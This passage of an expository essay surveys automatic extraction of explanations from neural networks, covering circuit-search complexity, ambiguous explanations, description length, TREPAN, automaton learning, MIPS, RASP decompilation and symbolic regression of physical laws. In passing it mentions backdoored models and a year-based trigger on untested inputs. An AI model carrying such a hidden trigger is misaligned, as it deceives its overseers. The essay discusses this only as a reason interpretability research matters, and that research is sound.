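- Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy. A program runs the network on examples with and without the concept and keeps the neurons whose activation is above a threshold in every example with it and below the threshold in every example without it.
- A program can find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It could remove neurons one at a time until the output on a chosen input changed, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons still produce the output, and at least one of them is essential to the circuit.
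- There is a similar shortcut for finding neurons that change the network's answer when a researcher replaces their activations with those from another input.
- It is feasible to test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small set. A set of 20 has about a million combinations. One of 40 has about a trillion.

Quasi-minimal circuits may explain why some automatic tools give interesting results despite the theorems. Adolfi and colleagues discuss an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that tests components one at a time and deletes those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Because the algorithm is fast, it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem of finding a circuit with no unnecessary parts, but it is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal one. Such a circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, and any description derived from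 it may be longer than necessary. The guarantee also covers only the chosen inputs. Whether an equally fast method exists for all possible inputs is an open problem.

Some of the hard problems also have a practical workaround. The local version of the circuit problem is NP-complete, so a program can translate it into satisfiability and use existing solvers, which are often fast on the formulas that arise in practice. The global version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, so it probably has no efficient translation into satisfiability. A principle is normally supposed to hold for all inputs, so finding one belongs with the harder, global version.

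### When several explanations pass the same tests

A search may succeed too often. Consider a small network with two binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons between input and output,

$$p = \max(0, a+b), \quad q = \max(0, a+b-1), \quad r = \max(0, a-b), \quad s = \max(0, b-a),$$

and it outputs 1 when $p - 2q + r + s$ is at least 1. Four neurons have 16 subsets, and six of these give all the right answers when the other neurons are set to zero. The two smallest are $\{p, q\}$ and $\{r, s\}$, which have no neuron in common. One suggests that the network counts the ones and cancels the count if it reaches two. The other suggests that it checks separately for each of the two ways in which the inputs can differ. Both have perfect fidelity.

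Further experiments would show that both accounts are incomplete. If only $p$ and $q$ mattered, removing $p$ would break the network, but every output is still correct. If only $r$ and $s$ mattered, removing $q$ would change nothing, but the network then outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The remaining explanation is that both mechanisms run side by side. The ambiguity came from a weak test, and interventions on the whole network resolved it.

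Stronger tests do not always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on logical functions of this kind and enumerated every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit that reproduced the behaviour and then work out what its parts computed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other strategy was to start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network whose activations behaved like the algorithm's variables under intervention. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places.

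These networks were tiny, so the experiment does not measure how common the problem is in a language model. A larger network has more places where an algorithm could fit, but a more complicated task also gives a wrong algorithm more chances to fail. Finding out by counting would be hard, because Adolfi and colleagues show that even counting the circuits sufficient for one input is #P-complete.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a substitute for a network that takes less compute can use any rule that gives the same outputs. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of the change, and any two that do so are equally useful. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when explanations agree on everything tested but differ on something untested, such as what a model does when the year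 is 2024. It is also a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract a scientific law from a network, because they then need new data about the world to choose between the candidates.

Two explanations that look different may also be compatible. The teams that disagreed about how networks combine permutations had each missed structure that Wu and colleagues later found. An automatic procedure could keep all the surviving explanations and search for an experiment that would distinguish between them. If it finds none, reporting several candidates would be more honest than presenting the shortest as the mechanism.

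### How much there would be to read

Even if the search succeeds and the explanation is unique, it may be enormous. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts, such as invented biographies, so that the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

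At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. English text carries very roughly 1 bit of information per character, because much of each word is predictable from what comes before. Written out as English, the contents would take about 16 billion characters. With six characters per word, including the space, the calculation is

$$\frac{16 \times 10^9}{6} \approx 2.7 \times 10^9 \text{ words}, \qquad \frac{2.7 \times 10^9}{250 \times 60 \times 2{,}000} \approx 90 \text{ years},$$

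for someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. At 3.6 bits per parameter it would take about 160 years. Many current models are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

This calculation gives an upper limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Real training data repeats some facts constantly and others hardly ever, so a real model may store less than this limit.

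Most of the 90 years would also be spent on things that nobody would call principles. A list of birth dates has no shorter form, because no date follows from the others. General rules can be much shorter than the behaviour they cover. A table of all the sums the adder can perform would have about a million lines, but two formulas produce them all. If the knowledge in a language model is mainly facts plus a modest amount of machinery for using them, the machinery might fit in a book. Nobody knows the proportions, and the line between facts and machinery is unclear. Grammar, for example, has general rules but also thousands of idioms and exceptions, each of which is both a small rule and a fact.

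People also rarely need to read all of a long description. Engineers consult the documentation for the component that has failed. If an extracted description had a good index, readers could look up how a model does multiplication or what it associates with a certain drug. This works less well for finding out whether the model ever does something, because the answer could be anywhere in the description. A program would have to search it. This may still be much easier than searching the weights, but the reader would have to trust the search program as well as the extraction.

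### Whether a short account exists

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for the short account in a network's code rather than in its trained weights. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to specify a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that the code is far easier to understand than the resulting weights, and conjecture that the same is true of brains. On this view, neuroscientists should focus more on the rules of learning and development and less on what each neuron ends up doing.

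This is good advice for someone who wants to know why networks of a certain kind work, but it is less useful for questions about one particular network. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The same code can produce a model with or without a backdoor, depending on the training data. The code and data together determine the network, apart from random choices made during training, but working out the result means running the training, which produces the weights without explaining them.

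Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist and creator of Mathematica, has a more radical reason for doubt. Much of his work concerns cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. In the one he calls Rule 30, each cell's new value is

$$x_i' = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \text{ or } x_{i+1}),$$

where $\oplus$ again gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The rule fits on one line, but it produces such an irregular pattern that nobody knows a general shortcut to a distant row other than computing the rows before it. Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible.

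In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram replaced neural networks with simple systems of this kind. He trained them by making random changes and keeping those that did not make performance worse, with goals such as producing a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps. The training often worked, but the successful systems generally showed no recognisable mechanism. He concludes that machine learning mostly picks out pieces of complicated computation that happen to fit together and do the job, much as someone might build a wall from stones of whatever shape they find. If he is right, there may be no general explanation of how trained networks work.

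His argument combines two properties that don't always occur together, unpredictable behaviour and a mechanism with no short description. Rule 30 is irreducible in the sense that its long-term behaviour is hard to predict, but its mechanism is very simple to state. A neural network's output takes a fixed and modest number of steps to compute, but the description of those steps contains billions of numbers. Extraction would fail if the network's weights had no shorter description, and unpredictable behaviour alone does not imply that they have none.

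Some networks have no description much shorter than their own weights. Fewer than $2^{n-9}$ descriptions are at least ten bits shorter than a string of $n$ bits, so fewer than one in 500 of all such strings can have such a description. Almost every random setting of a network's weights is therefore incompressible. Training does not choose weights at random, though, and the adder and clock-arithmetic networks show that it can arrive at mechanisms people can write down. Those tasks had short solutions to begin with. The two sides disagree about whether training also finds short solutions to tasks such as translation, or whether such solutions exist. A procedure's failure to find an explanation cannot settle this, because no general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description of something.

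The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety, has proposed a conjecture that points the other way. It takes its inspiration from an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, states a version for computation. Take a reversible circuit, a chain of simple logical operations that never sends two inputs to the same output, and let it act on strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit is random, each of them has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, so the expected number that do is

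$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n.$$

For $n = 10$, that is 1,024 inputs. The chance of there being none is about $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$, so a circuit with no such input would be an outrageous coincidence unless its structure explained it.

The conjecture is that every circuit with the strange property has an explanation that a computer can check. More exactly, it is that there is a fast algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice of reasonable length, which serves as the explanation. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the algorithm accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice need not be a proof. A short proof may not exist, because showing that no input of some kind exists is a co-NP problem, like checking a rule. The conjecture avoids this difficulty by allowing the algorithm to accept some circuits that lack the property.

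A network that performs well would also be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random. If a similar principle holds for trained networks, there is a checkable reason for their performance, and Wolfram's systems would have reasons too, even if nobody has recognised them. But the conjecture is unproven and concerns logical circuits. It also provides no method for finding the advice, which may be the hardest part. The length of the advice can grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, but the advice could still be longer than the circuit. A machine could check an explanation that long for a language model, but no person could read it.

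## Turning a small network into a program

Most of these difficulties are smaller in smaller networks. When a network has only a few neurons, a computer can search exhaustively, the description fits on a page, and researchers often know an algorithm to compare it with. Automatic extraction has worked best on networks this small. Some methods feed the network inputs and build a simpler model that gives the same answers. Others derive a program from the network's weights and activations.

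### Imitating a network with a decision tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a program that turns a trained classifier into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-building software learns from a fixed set of examples and soon runs short of them, because after four yes-or-no tests a typical branch has only a sixteenth of the examples left. TREPAN generates more examples and labels them with the network's own classifications. If a branch covers patients over 60 with high blood pressure, TREPAN generates more patients who fit that description. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real or generated examples before choosing each test.

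The tests can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which suits networks because a neuron also adds up evidence. TREPAN does not use the same feature in two such tests along one path, because generating an input that passes both might then require solving a hard satisfiability problem.

TREPAN extends the tree first at the branch $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

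where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that receives 20% of inputs and agrees with the network on 80% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 5% and agrees on half of them scores 0.025, so it has to wait. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity with a small tree, but it puts rare behaviour last. A branch for something that happens once in 10,000 inputs can never score above 0.0001.

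One of the four test problems was to recognise the parts of DNA that code for proteins. TREPAN's trees for this problem had an average of 10 internal nodes and agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases. Trees that a standard program learned directly from the data had 155 nodes and were slightly less accurate (90.3%, against 91.4% for TREPAN's). Across the four problems, TREPAN's trees agreed with the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik had capped the trees at 15 nodes to keep them readable, so larger trees might have matched the network more closely.

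TREPAN doesn't use the network's internals, so it would work on any classifier but can achieve at most external fidelity. It also draws each feature of its invented inputs separately, so it may produce combinations that never occur in reality and use up part of a small tree describing the network's outputs for them.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A recurrent network reads sequences of any length, so the natural way to describe it is as an automaton rather than a decision tree, which takes a fixed list of features. Giles and Omlin extracted such automata in the 1990s by dividing the range of each stored number into intervals and treating every combination of intervals as a possible state. With 50 stored numbers and only two intervals each, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a quadrillion.

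*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoided this explosion by letting the automaton grow only when the network's answers required it. It used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns from a teacher who can answer whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher has to supply a string on which it fails.

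Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. L\* tests it on the empty string (accepted), 0 (accepted) and 1 (rejected), so the automaton needs at least two states. L\* then tests 10 (rejected) and 11 (accepted). It proposes a two-state automaton that fits all five results, in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

A network can answer the first kind of question, since it only has to classify a string. Checking a whole automaton is much harder, because there are infinitely many strings and the automaton and the network might differ on very few of them. To find these differences, Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's hidden states (the numbers it carries from one step to the next) into a few regions. If the two automata classify a string differently, one of them must be wrong, and running the network on that string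 shows which. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string becomes its counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, the program divides one of its regions and tries again. The method looks inside the network only to find strings worth testing. Even when the two automata agree, both could still be wrong.

The researchers tried the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages such as "no three 0s in a row". It recovered all seven from trained networks in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on larger, randomly generated languages, and the method recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them.

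The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search for counterexamples showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A 400-second search with random strings found no such error. But the method could not produce a usable description of this network. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose answers on the training examples were close to random.

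Using an automaton also limits what the method can describe. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, because it would need a new state for each additional level. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on brackets that were correct up to a depth of eight. Someone reading such an automaton would have to notice the pattern and work out the counting rule themselves.

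L\* also proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. Two networks that accept the same strings should therefore lead to the same automaton, even if one counts and the other has memorised a table. A method has to examine the networks' internals to tell them apart.

### How MIPS derives a program from the inside

MIPS, the software that extracted the ripple-carry adder, begins before there is a network to explain. It trains one itself, and tries to find the smallest that will do. The networks are recurrent and have the form

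$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ is the hidden state and $y_i$ is the output. Five whole numbers fix the size: how many numbers the hidden state contains, and the width and depth of the two small networks that compute $f$ and $g$. That allows about 75 million designs. Michaud and colleagues ranked them by simplicity and had MIPS try more and more complex ones, with five random starts each, until a network made no mistakes on the test examples. MIPS then searches back towards the simpler designs by repeatedly halving the interval. For 16 of the 62 tasks in their benchmark, a single stored number was enough. To repeat the input from $k$ steps earlier, the smallest network stored $k+1$ numbers, which is exactly what the task requires.

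Even a minimal network usually has weights that look random. One reason is that the same computation can be written in many ways. A network that needs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, can equally well store $a+b$ and $a-b$, as long as later weights undo the mixture. If the update is linear, $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$, and the output depends on $Uh_i$, then for any invertible matrix $A$ the replacements

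$$W \to AWA^{-1}, \quad V \to AV, \quad b \to Ab, \quad U \to UA^{-1}$$

change every weight but no output. MIPS uses this freedom to put the network into a normal form. It looks for the $A$ that leaves $W$ with as few non-zero entries as possible, all of them on the diagonal or just above it where it can. Further steps simplify how the input enters and remove unnecessary constants, and weights within 0.01 of a whole number become that number.

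The effect is easiest to see on a network that adds up the last five inputs. Without the normal form, MIPS produced a correct program whose five variables start at values such as 198 and 483, with updates like

$$b' = b - c - d - e + x + 480.$$

In the second program, the first variable takes the newest input, each of the others takes its neighbour's old value, and the output is $a+b+c+d+e$. Both programs have the same fidelity, but most readers would recognise a list of the last five numbers only in the second.

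### Reading clusters as bits and integers

MIPS next runs the network on many examples and groups the hidden states into clusters. If the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS can treat each cluster as a combination of bits. The binary adder has four clusters, but the data doesn't indicate which one means "output 0, carry 1". MIPS therefore tries all $4! = 24$ ways to label them and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

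Most labellings are correct but awkward. Suppose the two bits stood for the output digit $y$ and for whether the output and the carry differ, $d$. The updates would be

$$y' = y \oplus d \oplus s \oplus t, \qquad d' = 0 \text{ if } y \oplus d,\ s \text{ and } t \text{ are all equal, otherwise } 1,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the incoming digits. This program also adds correctly, but both formulas need both stored bits. When the second bit is the carry itself, the formulas need only that bit and the inputs, and the familiar adder appears. MIPS has no idea of a carry. It arrives at one because the carry makes the program shorter.

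When a network stores integers, the hidden states tend to lie on a regular grid, which may be stretched, slanted and incomplete. Take a network with a single stored number whose values cluster at

$$1.7,\quad 3.2,\quad 6.2,\quad 7.7.$$

The gaps between pairs of points are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0. The largest number that divides all of them exactly is 1.5, so the points are evenly spaced apart from one that is missing. Subtracting 0.2 gives 1.5, 3.0, 6.0 and 7.5, and therefore

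$$\{1.7,\ 3.2,\ 6.2,\ 7.7\} = 1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2.$$

MIPS can now replace the stored values with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. An offset of −1.3 would have given 2, 3, 5 and 6, which work just as well. For several integers at once, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells.

Real activations are noisy, and even a little noise can make exact division fail. If the second point were at 3.21, the largest common divisor of the gaps would fall from 1.5 to 0.01, and the original grid would be lost. MIPS therefore accepts small remainders. It tries many tolerances and chooses the grid that gives the shortest description of the points, counting both the size of the integers and the leftover error.

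The functions $f$ and $g$ are now tables of bits or integers, and MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always write out every case that gives a 1. If only the number of 1s among the inputs matters, it can also use their sum, which is how the carry becomes "the sum is greater than 1". For integers, it first tries a linear formula and then searches all formulas of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. It puts these formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

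### What MIPS recovered

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. For comparison, Michaud and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, to write programs for the same tasks from examples, and it solved 30.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo did not |
|---|---|---|
| **MIPS solved it** | 19 | 13 |
| **MIPS did not** | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, the running parity of a string of bits, and step-by-step simulations of a moving body. MIPS contains no library of known algorithms, so its success on these tasks is evidence that the programs came from the networks.

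The totals do not show which method is better, and Michaud and colleagues do not claim that they do. GPT-4 Turbo was given only a short example and three attempts, whereas each network trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. The selection of tasks also favoured MIPS, because the researchers dropped every task that their networks had failed to learn perfectly. That was reasonable for testing extraction, but it means that the success rate of 32 out of 62 applies only to networks that had learned their task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo was also not given the networks, so its programs describe the task and would be the same whatever mechanism a network had learned.

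A more serious limitation is that MIPS trains its own networks and searches for a minimal one to explain, whereas someone who wants to explain an existing network can't choose its size. A larger network might learn the same task with spare copies of the carry or with a different algorithm.

### Why it failed on the rest

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states were almost discrete but too noisy or distorted for the software to find the right grid. For one task, subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one, the resulting table had the wrong integer in a few places. A person could guess the formula from the table, but MIPS looks for a formula that fits every entry, and none did. The researchers report that many failures were near misses of this kind.

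Other networks, trained to name the most frequent digit so far, kept the information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states. MIPS cannot express continuous quantities. Better noise handling would not help, because the assumption that the network is a finite state machine is wrong for these networks.

The failures also show how narrow the successes are. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although carrying works the same way in each. It recovered a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. A person who understood one of these programs could write the others by changing a number. MIPS starts from scratch on each network, so its success depends on whether that network has tidy hidden states.

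For bits, the number of labellings is another obstacle. With $b$ bits there are $(2^b)!$ of them:

| Bits stored | Clusters | Labellings to try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 5 | 32 | about $3 \times 10^{35}$ |

MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not for the last four. A network needs at least 8 distinct states for three bits and 16 for four, so the labelling search may be the reason it failed on four. A cleverer search could do better, for example by using the parallelograms that the clusters sometimes form, but Michaud and colleagues found that the other arrangements look more random.

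### Transformers built from known programs

Recurrent networks pass everything through one hidden state, which is the obvious place for MIPS to look. Transformers have no such bottleneck, because each layer can use information from every earlier position in the input. A program for a transformer therefore needs different instructions, which RASP, a programming language from 2021, provides. A RASP program selects positions, combines the information from them, and applies functions at each position, much as attention heads and layers of neurons do.

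In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. This gives researchers networks whose underlying programs are already known, as Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for. One researcher used Tracr to make about 550,000 pairs of programs and weights, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. For 73% of the compiled networks, the translation did the same thing as the original program. It matched the original exactly for only 26% of them, mostly because many programs can be written in several equivalent ways.

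These results probably don't carry over to trained networks. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in neat patterns, with no superposition, while trained weights look like noise. The translator also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated, and at that ratio, one for a large language model would be too large to build. To make the test more realistic, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a procedure that converts compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. Even then, the researcher knows that a short program exists, because the network was compiled from one.

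### Transformers trained in the ordinary way

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked without that guarantee. They trained small, standard transformers in the style of GPT-2 on tasks such as sorting, copying and checking brackets, and then tried to recover programs from them. Others had made the problem easier by training special transformers whose discrete internal values make them easy to convert into code.

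Their method first translates the transformer exactly into a program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP. This is possible for every transformer of this type whose layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations) can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The program has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a transformer with one layer and four attention heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Such a program matches the transformer exactly but is no easier to understand than the weights.

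The second stage is to shorten it. The software removes operations whose removal hardly changes the output, working on groups of lines so that it never has to write out all 16 million. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "select the positions where this token also occurs". Both of the programs above shrank to three lines. They compute

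$$a(i) = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} \text{token}(j),$$

where $\text{token}(j)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character at position $j$. The average is therefore the share of each character so far. For the string "b a b c" it is one quarter for a, one half for b and one quarter for c, and the program outputs the largest, b.

The program for copying a list of numbers with no repeats is less obvious. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has just written 23. The program labels every position with the number before it, then finds the position labelled 23 and outputs the number there, which is 6. The software produced this program without human help. Researchers had already found the same mechanism by hand in language models and named it the induction head.

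Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if its output matched the transformer's at every position that mattered, on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150, because theorists had conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. The results largely fit this conjecture. On all eight algorithmic tasks where some transformer handled longer inputs, the method found a program for that transformer, but it found none for the best transformers on the other three tasks. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where transformers handled longer inputs and on none of the other three.

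The extracted programs were also fairly consistent. Ten transformers were trained from different random starts to find the most frequent character. After pruning, they contained seven different circuits, but all ten gave the same program, because the program doesn't depend on which layer or head performs a computation. The programs for copying longer patterns were less consistent, with seven transformers giving four different programs. Over all eight tasks, the method succeeded on 56 of 80 transformers, but on the counting task it succeeded on only one in ten.

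### Whether a failure means there is no program

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on transformers that don't cope with longer inputs to the networks themselves, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts with no short program behind them. Some evidence supports this. They took six transformers that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on long inputs, and looked only for programs that matched them up to that length. The method found programs for three of them but still failed on the other three, so high accuracy on the training task does not guarantee a program that this method can find.

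The five formal languages on which the method failed are harder to explain this way. The transformers were 100% accurate on all of them, even at three times the training length. One has the simple rule that no string may contain three 0s in a row. The failures came from layer normalisation, which in those networks performed a computation that a linear operation could not reproduce. So the method can miss simple mechanisms that its set of operations cannot express.

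Vocabulary also explains much of the difference between this method's results and those of MIPS. MIPS failed to extract a program for finding the most frequent digit because the information was continuous, but averaging is a basic operation in D-RASP, and the program takes three lines. On addition and parity, MIPS succeeded and this method failed. MIPS worked from recurrent networks, which can carry a bit from step to step. The best transformer at addition was right only half the time, even at the lengths it had trained on, so there was no working adder to extract. A general procedure would need several target languages and a way to choose between them.

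The method's standards are looser than those of MIPS in two ways. It accepts a 90% match, so a program can be wrong on one input in ten. It is also not always fully automatic, because someone has to examine the inputs and outputs when no function in the library fits. This happened with one step of the sorting program. At each number, the program gathers the larger numbers, giving most weight to the next one up, and then applies a function that the software could not name. The researchers looked at twelve sample inputs and saw that the function picks the entry with the most weight.

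These transformers had at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could become a short RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for individual tasks, which would let researchers replace parts of a model with code even if the rest stayed opaque. The best evidence for this so far is the induction heads found in real models. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a language model.

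## Drawing equations and concepts from scientific and game-playing models

People already had algorithms for sorting, copying and addition, so the programs researchers recovered from small networks taught them about the networks but nothing new about the tasks. Scientists also train networks on data that nobody fully understands, and a description extracted from such a network could teach them something about the world. Whether the description holds for data the network never saw then matters more than how closely it matches the network, so a formula that predicts better than the network is an improvement.

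The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes discovering symbolic rules as harder but more informative than identifying which inputs a network relies on. Most such work uses symbolic regression, and the main difficulty is making the problem small enough for it to handle.

### Fitting formulas to a network's messages

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so symbolic regression soon becomes impractical on raw data. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to break the search into parts. Suppose an unknown law combines two functions, and there are a billion candidate formulas for each. A joint search has to consider $10^{18}$ pairs. If a network has learned the two functions as separate components, the software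 can fit each one alone and consider only two billion formulas.

They used a graph network, which treats particles as points joined by lines. One component, $\phi^e$, takes the properties of two particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second component, $\phi^v$, turns the total into a prediction of the particle's acceleration:

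$$a_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big),$$

where $v_i$ stands for the properties of particle $i$. Physicists calculate acceleration in the same way, by adding up the forces on a body and dividing by its mass. But nothing in the training requires the messages to be forces. With 100 numbers per message, the network could encode the interaction in countless other ways.

Short messages leave the network much less freedom. If the network is always right for any number of particles, and we ignore mass, then applying $\phi^v$ to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the outputs, so $\phi^v$ must be linear in the messages. If a message also has exactly as many components as a force, $\phi^v$ can usually be inverted, in which case the message must be a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation or stretch.

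Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles under four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. When they put no limit on the messages, symbolic regression didn't recover the law in any of the eight simulations. When they limited the messages to two or three components, to match the dimensions of the simulation, it recovered the law in all eight. They also tried keeping 100 components and penalizing the total size of the messages, which pushed most components towards zero. Symbolic regression then recovered the law in six simulations, failing on the two with electric charges. Unlike the fixed limit, the penalty doesn't require knowing the right number of components in advance.

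The unrestricted networks predicted about as well as the others on most of these systems. In the two-dimensional spring simulation, for example, the three errors were 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. A network's accuracy therefore did not indicate whether it would yield a law.

The regression software, eureqa, combines and mutates formulas and returns the best one it finds at each level of complexity. Cranmer and colleagues chose among these by how much each reduces the error for the complexity it adds:

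$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})}.$$

The following formulas come from a simulation in which the force falls in proportion to distance. Here $m_2$ is the other particle's mass, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements, and $r$ is the distance.

| Complexity | Formula for one message component | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x / r^2$ | 7.93 | 0.68 |
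| 12 | $(\Delta y - 15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.238$ | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula, which has complexity 16, is correct. The true force has components proportional to $m_2\Delta x/r^2$ and $m_2\Delta y/r^2$, and this message component combines the two. When the researchers ran eureqa directly on the positions of six particles, without a network to split up the problem, it returned meaningless formulas that fitted the data badly.

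### A new formula for dark matter

The researchers had put all of these force laws into the simulations. They then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and collects in clumps called halos. Cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, given the halo's neighbours.

Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. With the penalty on message size, the network used only one of its 100 message components. Symbolic regression then gave

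$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density, $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius.

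To test whether the formula would hold elsewhere, the researchers repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and got a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the average error was 0.063 for the network and 0.081 for the formula. On the halos left out, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula lost some detail that the network had captured, but much of that detail seems to have been specific to the training data.

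What Cranmer and colleagues call a new law may be closer to an improved version of the old formula. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight stays almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops abruptly. At one and a half times that distance, the term in $r_{ij}$ is more than 3,000 times as large as $C_5$. The new formula therefore also adds up mass within a radius, but the radius is fitted to the data and the result is adjusted for the mass of the central halo. It has seven constants, compared with three in the formula designed by hand. Because the data came from a simulation of gravity, the formula summarises consequences of known physics, and only observations could show whether it describes the real universe.

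### Rediscovering gravity from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA position data, recorded every half hour, and kept three further years for checking. They did not give the network the masses. Instead, they gave each body one adjustable number to serve as its mass, which the network learned along with its weights.

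After testing more than a hundred million formulas, the software gave its highest score to

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

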